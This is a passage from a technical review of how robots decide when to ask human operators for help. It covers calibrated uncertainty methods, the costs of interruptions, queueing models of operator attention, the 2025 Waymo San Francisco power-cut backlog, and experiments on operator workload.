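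Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop the assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system, UPS, predicts the results of ten possible movements and adds the option "none of the above". If several results could be what the person wants, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and later learns from the correction. With UPS, people intervened in 6% of steps as a real robot placed a cup in a bin, compared with 10% when they watched the robot and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control software disagreed.

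*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. Earlier methods that treated each step as a separate example missed their targets. With a 90% target, one navigation model's sets of possible moves included the right move only 85.4% of the time. ENCP instead calibrates on the worst step of each route, which raised the figure to 96.5%. But the average set grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7, which makes set size a less precise signal that the robot needs help. In buildings unlike those used for calibration, ENCP still usually missed the stricter target of including the right move at every step of a route.

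| System and task | Target | Success of robot alone | Success with help | Help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, sorting food | 75% | 38% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| KnowNo, kitchen tasks | 85% | 51% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| CoFineLLM, simulated grid | 95% | Not reported | 98.7% | 9.7% of steps |
| UPS, placing a cup | 85% | 35% | 85% after learning from corrections | 6% of steps while learning |
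| ENCP, few questions | Not applicable | 71.2% | 76.9% | 6.4% ask rate |
| ENCP, more questions | Not applicable | 71.2% | 91.1% | 32.3% ask rate |
| ENCP, most questions | Not applicable | 71.2% | 98.8% | 68.7% ask rate |

The tasks differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking of the systems. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, as intended, but the robot failed to carry out some of those plans. In the ENCP test, asking for help more often brought diminishing returns. Increasing the ask rate from zero to 32.3% raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points, and more than doubling the ask rate from there added fewer than 8 more. The helper in that test was software that always knew the right move, so a real operator's help would probably raise the success rate less.

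### What an interruption costs

These systems count requests or give each one a fixed penalty, but the effect of requests on people is harder to measure. *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, by Dahiya, Cai and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment in which 39 people watched video from either four or nine mobile robots and had to report any robot that stopped, circled on the spot or kept turning from side to side. Each robot had a fault about 30% of the time.

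Each person watched the robots for two minutes under each of three conditions, in varying order. One had no interruptions. In another, a notification appeared after every 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring and led to questions about a robot that might be faulty, much like a request for help. In the third, the notifications led to an unrelated task, copying out a message to a colleague.

The interruptions had no significant effect on the share of faults people reported (p = 0.81) or on how quickly they reported them (p = 0.95). The number of robots mattered much more. People who watched nine missed more faults and responded more slowly. But the interruptions raised the workload people reported in a standard questionnaire. Messages raised it more than questions about robots, and people found it harder to return to monitoring after a message. Among people with nine robots, the increase from robot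 questions alone was not significant.

This is weak evidence that interruptions leave performance unharmed. If a fault began while someone was dealing with an interruption, Dahiya and colleagues measured the response time only from when that person returned to monitoring, so it excludes the time the faulty robot had already spent waiting. People could also recognise each fault from a few seconds of video, so they had little to remember, whereas an operator interrupted halfway through planning a search has more to lose track of.

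Interruptions can also change how people see the robot. Mirsky's *Bad AI, Good AI* summarises an experiment by Mannem and others in which a robot interrupted a human teammate to learn about their task. People rated the interrupting robot as significantly less helpful, even when the team did no worse. A designer who measures only lost time will miss this effect, which could matter if annoyed operators start to ignore requests.

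### Needless requests

A robot that rarely asks for help may be competent, or it may be failing to ask when it should. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) therefore proposes two measures. The *overask rate* is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot is uncertain. The *overstep rate* is how often the robot is wrong when it is certain. A robot can also ask at the right time but offer the wrong options, such as an apple when someone has asked for a soda.

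Yuan and colleagues measured both kinds of error in the cup task, comparing UPS with an earlier system that chose movements in a similar way but had no calibration. The table shows how the trials ended, after any clarifying questions. Each row covers 20 trials, so one trial is 5%.

| System | Instructions | Right action | Justified request for help | Wrong action | Needless request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
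| Uncalibrated | Clear | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| UPS | Clear | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| UPS after learning | Clear | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Uncalibrated | Ambiguous | 50% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| UPS | Ambiguous | 65% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| UPS after learning | Ambiguous | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Calibration helped most with ambiguous instructions, reducing wrong actions from eight trials to two. After the robot had learned from people's corrections, it succeeded more often but no longer ended any trial with a request for help, and its wrong actions rose to four. These numbers are small, but designers may need to watch for missed requests as a robot improves.

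Software agents that use websites for people can ask many needless questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) examined 609 questions that such agents put to simulated users. Only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Asking more often does not reliably improve accuracy either. In tests of robots that assist people, *PACT* (2026) found that some methods with high task accuracy asked much less often than others.

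Even a well-timed question can get a bad answer. In one typical failure in *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asked users which year they meant, and they named 2025 or 2026, although the website had data only for 2024. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes that a robot check a person's correction against the world before relying on it, since the correction may be wrong.

The robot may also misunderstand a good answer. Pathak and Krishna first had their simulated person answer using the words in the robot's list of causes. When the person instead used natural phrases such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. Two other models did about as well as before. A designer who assumes the operator is right 95% of the time should therefore measure how often the robot acts correctly on the operator's answers.

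### Robots that are confidently wrong

The main weakness of on-demand intervention is that a robot that is wrong but confident does not ask for help, so the operator gets no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose the drone at the fork believes its guess is 99% likely to be right, when the true figure is 50%. It calculates an expected loss of 0.5 minutes from acting alone, so it flies on. The true expected loss is 25 minutes, compared with 8.5 minutes for asking with a 4-minute wait.

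Such errors can be dangerous. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person asking a household robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has not been in the bathroom but answers that the floor is dry, and the person may slip.

The confidence scores of the models that Pathak and Krishna tested were almost useless for judging whether their answers were correct. One model reported 50% confidence for every dropped object. Another reported 100%, even when it also answered that the cause could not be determined. The models were also poor at deciding when to ask for help. Three of the six asked every time, however large the penalty for asking. A fourth asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was so low that it should always have asked. Pathak and Krishna tested only small models, not the most capable ones.

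Conformal prediction helps with overconfidence that shows up during calibration. Before Wang and colleagues trained their model, it was confident and wrong so often that the calibrated sets contained all six possible actions, so the robot asked for help at every step instead of acting on its errors. But if the robot becomes overconfident only in conditions that the calibration examples did not cover, the threshold will not reflect this, and the robot may act on a single wrong option without asking for help.

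Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy instead of the model's stated confidence. A designer would test the robot on each type of failure, then have it ask for help every time it encounters a type on which its accuracy was below a chosen threshold. This requires enough test cases. With 25 per type, their accuracy estimates were uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, which could put a robot on the wrong side of the threshold. The method also doesn't cover types of failure that nobody has tested.

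For those cases, designers can add triggers that do not depend on the robot's confidence. For example, the drone software that compares each proposed search with a missing person's plausible locations can refer an implausible plan to the operator even when the planner's confidence is high.

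## What happens when a request for help goes unanswered?

Even a well-timed request for help can go unanswered if the operator is busy with another robot or the radio link has failed. How long the robot waits depends on how many robots share the operator, how long each answer takes, and whether the robots tend to need help at the same time.

### How many robots can one person manage?

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate this number from two averages. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long a person needs to bring the robot back to peak performance. The number of identical, independent robots that one operator can manage is the *fan-out*:

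fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose each drone in the hiker search can work alone for 28 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While one drone works alone, the operator has time to attend to 14 others, so the fan-out is 15.

Neglect time is shorter in cluttered surroundings and when the operator sets a higher threshold for acceptable performance. Interaction time includes the time the operator takes to work out what the robot has been doing, during which the robot's performance may keep falling. A clearer display can shorten this period, so Crandall and colleagues measure a robot's autonomy and its display together.

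In a mixed team, each robot must be able to work alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. A ground robot with a neglect time of 5 minutes could join two drones, which need 4 minutes of attention in total, but not three, which need 6.

### Why fan-out is a ceiling

An operator can manage 15 drones only if their requests for help are evenly spaced, with one arriving every 2 minutes, just as the operator finishes handling the previous one. Real requests bunch together, so some drones have to wait.

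A simple queue model shows how long. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and the operator can answer an average of μ per hour, with the length of each answer also varying at random. The average wait before the operator turns to a request is

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

Each drone asks about twice an hour, and an operator who needs 2 minutes per answer can handle 30 requests an hour.

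| Drones | Requests per hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 10 | 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 14 | 28 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 15 | 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

At the fan-out of 15, the operator has no spare time to clear a backlog, so the queue keeps growing. Crandall and colleagues therefore describe fan-out as an upper bound.

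The wait also changes sharply if the same ten drones send more or fewer requests. If bad weather raises the number of requests by 40%, from 20 an hour to 28, the average wait rises from 4 minutes to 28 minutes. If the operator instead sets prior constraints that settle a third of the original requests, the drones send about 13 an hour and the average wait falls to 1.6 minutes. An operator with a busy queue can therefore shorten the wait considerably by answering a common question once, before the mission.

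The model overstates long waits, however. With 28 requests an hour and a wait of 28 minutes, it implies that an average of 13 drones are waiting, but the team has only ten. The error arises because the formula keeps requests coming at the same rate however many drones are stuck, whereas a stalled drone sends no new requests. A version of the model that allows for this gives much shorter waits for ten drones:

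| Average time a drone works between requests | Wait in the simple model | Wait allowing for stalled drones |
|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes (a third fewer requests) | 1.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 28 minutes | 4 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| 20 minutes (40% more requests) | 28 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The waits are shorter partly because the drones are getting less done. With 15 drones, the corrected model gives an average wait of about 5 minutes, but only about 12 drones are working at any moment, compared with 14 if the timing were perfect. The simple model's steady flow of requests is more realistic for a fleet of thousands, where a few stalled robots make little difference to the total.

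Both versions also assume that the robots need help independently of one another. If fog stops all ten drones at once, the last one waits about 18 minutes and the average wait is 9 minutes, no matter how rarely they ask for help in clear weather.

### Which request should the operator see first?

When several robots are waiting, the order in which the operator helps them affects their average wait. Suppose three robots have problems that will take 8, 2 and 2 minutes to fix, and the robot with the 8-minute problem asked first. If the operator answers in order of arrival ("first in, first out"), the robots wait 0, 8 and 10 minutes, an average of 6. If the operator starts with the quickest problems ("shortest job first"), they wait 0, 2 and 4 minutes, an average of 2.

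Software could enforce the better order by showing the operator one request at a time. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested whether people work well this way. In their first experiment, 30 people each supervised six simulated robots searching an office building for victims. The main task was to spot victims on the robots' cameras and mark them on a map. When a robot failed, the person had to steer it to the next point on its route.

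Each person worked for 15 minutes with no alarms, 15 minutes with an open list of all the failed robots, and 15 minutes with a display that showed one failed robot at a time, in the order the alarms arrived. This last display showed the next alarm only after the person fixed the current robot or declared it dead. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repairs should not have mattered and the two alarm displays should have worked equally well.

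| Average per person, in seconds | No alarms | Open list | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before selecting failed robots | 1,210 | 933 | 1,120 |
| Delay before selecting robots with a victim in view | 1,559 | 1,303 | 1,548 |

People with the open list reacted to failures significantly faster than people with no alarms. They were also faster than people in either of the other conditions to reach robots that had found victims. But the displays made no significant difference to the number of victims people found, the area the robots covered or the workload people reported.

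The second experiment, with another 30 people and eight robots, included failures that took different amounts of time to fix, so a shortest-job-first display might do better than the open list.

| Average per person | Open list | Shortest job first | First in, first out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| False marks on the map | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |
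| Seconds from selecting a robot to marking the victim | 389 | 478 | 583 |

People fixed the most failures with the open list, although its lead over shortest job first was small. They also missed the most victims with it, probably because watching the list and choosing from it took time. They found it more frustrating as well. Again, the displays made no significant difference to the number of victims found.

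Lewis and colleagues suggest several reasons why showing one request at a time could hurt. Switching tasks takes more effort when someone else chooses the moment and the task. The next robot may be in a distant part of the building, so the operator has to work out its position and surroundings. A single alarm also gives no information about the other robots that need help. An operator who disagrees with the software's choice may start to ignore it. Shortest job first may have reduced some of these problems because it tended to group similar, brief repairs.

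The same team was more hopeful when it first reported the second experiment. In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) point out that shortest job first was never the worst display on any measure, and conclude that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively. The later paper stresses that the display did not beat the open list, although queueing theory had predicted it would. Both readings fit the data, since the differences were modest and depended on the measure. The participants were also beginners with at most eight robots, and a much longer list would be harder to read.

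A designer could combine the two approaches by showing the whole list and marking a recommended choice. The operator would keep an overview and could still group similar problems, but the experiments did not include such a display. Under shortest job first, a robot whose problem takes a long time to fix may never reach the front of the queue if short requests keep arriving, even if its problem is the most dangerous. This weakness would not appear when all failures are equally urgent.

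### Robots that stay out of the queue

A robot can also look at the queue and decide not to join it, which researchers call *balking*. The simplest version extends the rule for when to ask for help. Suppose an answer is worth R to the robot, each minute of waiting costs C, and the operator answers μ requests a minute. With n robots ahead of it, the robot should join if

R − nC/μ ≥ 0

An answer saves the drone at the fork in the valley 5.5 minutes, after subtracting the operator's time. Each drone ahead of it in the queue adds 2 minutes of waiting, so it should join the queue if two or fewer drones are ahead and guess if there are three or more.

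This rule comes from a 1969 model of customers in a queue. When applied to robots, it leaves out the consequences of failing without help and the delay that one robot's request causes for every robot that asks later.

In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, Raeissi and Farinelli (2018) trained simulated robots to decide when to join the queue for an operator's help. Five boats had to visit 30 places to monitor water quality, and three kinds of event could interrupt them. A boat that carried on without help had a 90% chance of failing if its battery was low, 40% if it was about to cross a dangerous area, and 20% if it was about to lose its connection. Failures took the operator extra time to fix, so a boat that wrongly stayed out of the queue could make the others wait longer.

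The boats learned by trial and error with a method called Q-learning. Each boat keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate how good each action a is in each state s. Here the action is to join the queue or carry on alone. After acting and receiving a reward r, the boat adjusts its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. The last part of the formula adds the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The reward for joining the queue fell with each boat already in it. A boat received a small reward for carrying on successfully and a penalty for failing.

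The most successful boats had access to the number of others waiting. In 30 test runs, they reduced the team's idle time by up to 68% compared with boats that always joined a first-in-first-out queue, and they waited 40% less than boats trained without the queue length. A single program that learned for all five boats together did slightly worse and took longer to train. It had to track which boats were waiting, even though this didn't matter because the boats were identical.

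Raeissi and Farinelli chose conditions in which balking was likely to help. If every boat had always asked, requests would have arrived at about 93% of the rate at which the operator could answer, as with the 14 drones in the table above. With a less busy operator, boats would spend less time idle, so balking would save less. The only harm from a failure was lost time, which the researchers give as a reason for accepting some failures. If a failed boat could sink or injure a swimmer, the penalty would have to be much higher, and the boats would learn to ask more often. A random number generator stood in for the operator, so the test does not show how a person would react to boats that only sometimes ask about a problem.

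### Waiting until a deadline

A robot waiting in the queue for help can still change its plan. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) criticise designs that hand a decision to a person once and leave it with them. They propose *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are planned sequences of steps for a decision. For example, an agent might ask a person, wait until a deadline, and then make the decision itself. It might also change its arrangements with others to delay the decision and give the person more time.

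Software assistants for a research group used the method. If a user seemed likely to be late for a meeting, the assistant could ask what to do, postpone the meeting if no answer came, and eventually decide without the user. Postponing gave the user longer to reply but wasted the other attendees' time, so the assistant used a Markov decision process to weigh the value of a better decision against the disruption.

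The drone at the fork also needs a deadline, unless its request is certain to have reached the operator. Suppose the average wait is 4 minutes and an answer is equally likely to arrive in each minute, however long the drone has already waited. If the operator has received the request, the expected remaining wait after 20 minutes of silence is still 4 minutes, which is less than the 5.5 minutes an answer would save.

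A deadline becomes useful when silence may mean that no answer is coming. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the request was lost. After t minutes without an answer, the probability that the operator received it is

p(t) = 0.9e^(−t/4) / (0.9e^(−t/4) + 0.1)

Each further minute of waiting loses 1 minute and brings an expected gain of about p(t) × 5.5 / 4 minutes. The gain exceeds the loss while p(t) is above 73%, which it is for about the first 5 minutes, so the drone should wait that long and then guess. With this deadline, the expected loss from asking is 9.5 minutes, slightly better than the 10 minutes for guessing at once. Without a deadline, the drone might hover until its battery ran out.

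The drone can also wait longer if it does something useful in the meantime. If searching the slopes near the fork cuts the loss from each minute of waiting from 1 to 0.4, the best deadline moves from 5 minutes to about 12. On a busy day when the average wait is 28 minutes, a drone that can only hover should not wait at all. A fixed deadline that works well on a quiet day can therefore be wrong when many robots need help.

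### Stop, do less or guess

The designer still has to choose a fallback behaviour, which is what the robot does while it waits and what it does if no answer comes. It can stop, continue in a reduced mode, or act on its best guess. For the drone at the fork, the expected costs in minutes are:

| Fallback behaviour | Answer takes 4 minutes | Answer takes 28 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hover until the answer comes | 8.5 | 32.5 |
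| Search the nearby slopes until the answer comes | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| Guess at once | 10 | 10 |

Stopping suits a robot that is out of everyone's way and could do lasting harm by making a mistake. A robot arm can often stop safely in the middle of a task. Stopping is riskier for a hovering drone, which uses up its battery, and for a car at a junction, which blocks the road.

In a reduced mode, the robot does something safer or more limited than its original task. Several companies described such fallbacks in letters to US senator Edward Markey, who had asked how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The robotaxi company Zoox wrote that its vehicles can also pull over without a connection to its staff. These are the companies' own descriptions,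 and the letters include no figures on how often the fallbacks work.

Guessing makes sense when mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse, or when delay is more dangerous than a mistake. But the robot asked for help because its confidence in its guess was low, so a designer who lets it guess anyway gives up the protection the request was meant to provide. Constraints set in advance can limit the damage. For example, a drone that guesses which branch of the valley to search should still obey the rule against flying over the runway.

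Designers can also reduce the number of requests by running fewer robots. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and will call in more people, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. In the queue model, going from 14 robots to 12 cuts the wait from 28 minutes to 8.

### How Waymo's remote assistance works

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a large fleet of robotaxis run by Waymo, the leading robotaxi company in the United States, asked for help all at once. Waymo's operators, called remote assistance agents, do not watch the cars or steer them. When a car detects an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a shared pool of agents. An available agent gives advice and then returns to the pool. The car can accept or reject the advice.

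According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of them on their own before an agent replies.

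A shared pool makes good use of operators' time. In the simple queue model, drones wait an average of 4 minutes when one operator handles ten of them, but 1.6 minutes when two operators share twenty, because neither operator sits idle while a drone waits for the other.

The ratio of 43 cars to one agent works only if the cars rarely request help. If each answer took 30 seconds, each car would have to drive for an average of 21 minutes between requests. A car that requests help at every dark traffic light in a city centre could do so every few minutes.

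### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, that it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. This time, the cars sent so many requests that the agents fell behind.

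Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a fuller account in January. The city's side is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights begin to fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
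| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 15:00 | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
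| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, though some later accounts misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

In more than 96% of the stops, the Waymo car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The count includes cars held up by congestion or other drivers as well as those stopped at dark traffic lights. On the same day, Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark lights.

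These figures don't include how long the cars stood still. A two-minute stop and an hour-long stop both count towards the 96% if the car eventually drove on. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative at a hearing in early January declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number three weeks later but not the durations, so nobody outside the company and its regulators can work out how long the typical car waited.

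The city's records show some of the consequences. SFMTA found 42 reports involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes the true numbers were higher, since its staff prioritized running the service over paperwork. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city documented at least four such incidents.

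The backlog also affected people trying to reach Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00 and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Each stalled car could therefore lead to a second request, from a person, that also went unanswered.

### Why the cars got stuck

Experts outside Waymo at first suspected that the power cut had disrupted the mobile network, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo instead blames the number of requests for help. The evidence comes from Waymo, but the explanation fits the timeline, since the cars coped with dark traffic lights for hours before the requests surged. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed,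 and called the event an "operational management failure".

The rule for requesting confirmation was reasonable for a single car, because a confirmation normally took seconds and might prevent a crash. But Waymo forecasts staffing from the usual number of requests in each city and at each time of day, and a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. A car that receives an answer then drives on to the next unlit traffic light, where it may send another request, so answering requests does not clear the queue as it would after a single burst.

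During the power cut, slow replies from Waymo's agents led to a more obstructive fallback than a lost connection would have. When the connection to the agents fails, the cars are designed to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Cars waiting for confirmation instead stayed where they were, sometimes at a junction, until an agent replied.

The order in which agents answered requests may also have mattered. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the stuck cars were blocking others. An agent who helps a car in the middle of a jam can't get it moving until the car in front has moved. First-in-first-out and shortest-job-first scheduling don't account for this, because both treat each request as separate.

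### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as having lost power, which gives all the cars there more information and makes them less likely to ask about a dark traffic light. One instruction can replace many separate answers, much as prior constraints shortened the drones' queue. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests, so that staff can respond sooner.

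At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and reported further changes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, these included more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. But Waymo's representatives would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a manager says the company has improved its staffing for major incidents but gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot judge whether Waymo could handle a similar surge from a cause it has not prepared for.

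City officials also asked Waymo to connect its software to the messages that emergency services send telling companies to avoid an area. Dispatchers sent two such messages about a fire on the evening of the power cut, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew on its way there. If the cars treated these messages as hard constraints, they could avoid the area without an agent's help. Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the hearing.

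Regulators have focused on response times and emergency planning. From 1 July 2026, a California law requires companies to have a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. SFMTA asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and to test those plans with local agencies. Senator Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance across the industry, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

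Marking a region as blacked out helps only with dark traffic lights. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that Waymo also stopped using freeways nationwide that month after a California ban.

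## What do experiments show about workload and team performance?

In most experiments, teams perform best when the robots can keep working without instructions and a person can still redirect them. The effort this requires of the person is less clear, partly because researchers measure workload in different ways and rarely record when the effort occurs.

### How researchers measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is with a questionnaire. The best known, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers can also give the operator a second task, such as solving puzzles, because an operator whose robots need constant attention will have little left for the puzzles. Or they can time how long the operator spends dealing with the robots.

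Timing gives the *robot attention demand*, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. If IT is the interaction time and NT is the neglect time, then

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

Fan-out is 1 divided by attention demand, so the drones in the earlier example, with a fan-out of 15, each have an attention demand of 1/15, or about 7%.

These measures can conflict. Someone may keep up with the puzzles only by working much harder, and someone else may find a mission easy because they have stopped checking on the robots. Researchers therefore often also measure *situational awareness*, which is how well a person knows what is happening, understands it and can predict what will happen next. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which very light workloads, as well as very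 heavy ones, reduced people's performance and awareness.

### Two hundred simulated searchers

Hardin and Goodrich had people supervise 200 simulated robots in a wilderness search. The map contained five missing people, ten backpack items scattered around each of them, and hundreds of unrelated objects. Everything the robots found went into a queue, and the supervisor kept or rejected each item. Each mission lasted up to ten minutes.

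A searcher could choose its own areas and sweep them coarsely, comb a small area around a backpack item, or search an assigned area and then wait for orders. The experiment compared three ways of deciding which of these it did:

- **Adaptive autonomy:** The searchers decided, and the supervisor only sorted the finds. When the supervisor confirmed a backpack item, some of the searchers combed the area around it.
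- **Adjustable autonomy:** The supervisor made every change, drew search areas on the map and assigned searchers to them.
- **Mixed initiative:** The supervisor could assign searchers, but they also reacted to confirmed items by themselves and chose new areas when they finished.

In the first experiment, 12 people completed four missions each, with either 200 or 400 unrelated objects on the map. The extra objects made more work, and the average time before the supervisor classified an item rose from 926 to 1,726 simulator steps under adjustable autonomy and from 511 to 2,059 under mixed initiative. But neither the extra objects nor the type of control significantly affected the main task of finding the missing people. Hardin and Goodrich attribute this to the other searchers, who kept making progress while some items waited to be classified. With only 12 participants, the experiment could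 also have missed a modest difference.

In their second experiment, with 18 people, Hardin and Goodrich made the searchers slower and half as likely to notice what they passed. This made a coarse sweep less likely to succeed, so the supervisor's choices mattered more.

| Result | Adaptive autonomy | Adjustable autonomy | Mixed initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | Lowest | Second highest | Highest, about 57% |
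| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |
| Share of the area covered | Almost 90% | Below 55% | 63% |
| Share of time searchers were idle | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Average steps to classify an item | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The searchers covered the most ground under adaptive autonomy but found the fewest people. During a coarse sweep, a searcher had only a 25% chance of noticing an object on each pass. If passes are independent, four of them raise the chance to 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, so it is better to search a likely place again before moving to an unlikely one. Unlike the searchers' own software, supervisors repeated searches in this way.

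Mixed initiative required less management work than adjustable autonomy because searchers that finished an area found something else to do. It still required more of the supervisor's attention than adaptive autonomy, in which the supervisor only had to sort what the searchers found.

Some supervisors also had a map shaded to show where missing people were likely to be, although one of the five shaded regions was wrong. The shading hardly changed the probability of success under mixed initiative, which was 57.5% with it and 56.9% without. Supervisors often sent searchers on long journeys when other searchers were closer, and Hardin and Goodrich suggest that the lost time cancelled out the benefit of knowing where to look.

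Only the supervisor could see the shading. The searchers' software did not use it as a reward map, so the experiment did not test constraints set in advance. All three conditions concerned who directs the robots during a mission. Even under mixed initiative, the supervisor and the software never edited a draft plan together.

Hardin and Goodrich say that for mixed initiative to work with large teams, the robots must usually be able to make progress without waiting for a person, and the display must help the person quickly understand and change what several robots are doing. They add that the person and the robots should be good at different things. In their study, supervisors were better at judging where to look, and the software was better at spreading many searchers over the ground.

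### A robot that can carry on without an answer

*Plan or not* (2014) examined robots that do not have to wait. Nineteen students each worked with one simulated robot in a damaged office building and had 20 minutes to report the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible. A minute after the start, each student learned which doors might be blocked, but the robot did not. The students also had to solve spatial puzzles, with a penalty for wrong answers.

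After every action, the robot beeped, listed the actions it could take next and gave the participant 10 seconds to choose one. For some participants, the robot had a planner, which highlighted the action it intended to take and went ahead with it if the participant did not respond. For the others, the robot had no planner and waited if the participant did not respond. The two conditions therefore differed in what the robot did without a response, as well as in whether it had a planner.

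Teams whose robot had a planner performed better. The planning robot working alone had to push doors to discover which were blocked, yet it did at least as well as the robot without a planner did with a person's help.

People with the planning robot also did better on the puzzles. Their robot had a fan-out of 2.30, compared with 1.66 for the other robot, which means it took up about 43% of their time instead of 60%. Yet the two groups rated their mental workload almost the same (p = 0.98). The researchers suggest that people did not trust the planning robot at first and preferred to rely on themselves. If so, they still felt they had to keep watch, even though the robot took up less of their time.

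The researchers found no significant difference in situational awareness, and suggest that highlighting the next action kept people informed. However, an F value of 3.50 in a group this size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, not the 0.67 they report, so a larger experiment might well have found a difference. The robot also had only three kinds of action, which made its plans easy to follow.

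### Search missions with real robots

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested what an operator adds to robots that can already explore alone. Four of their 16 missions were hour-long runs from an earlier cave exercise that they analysed afterwards. In those runs, operators steered robots by hand only 3.6% of the time.

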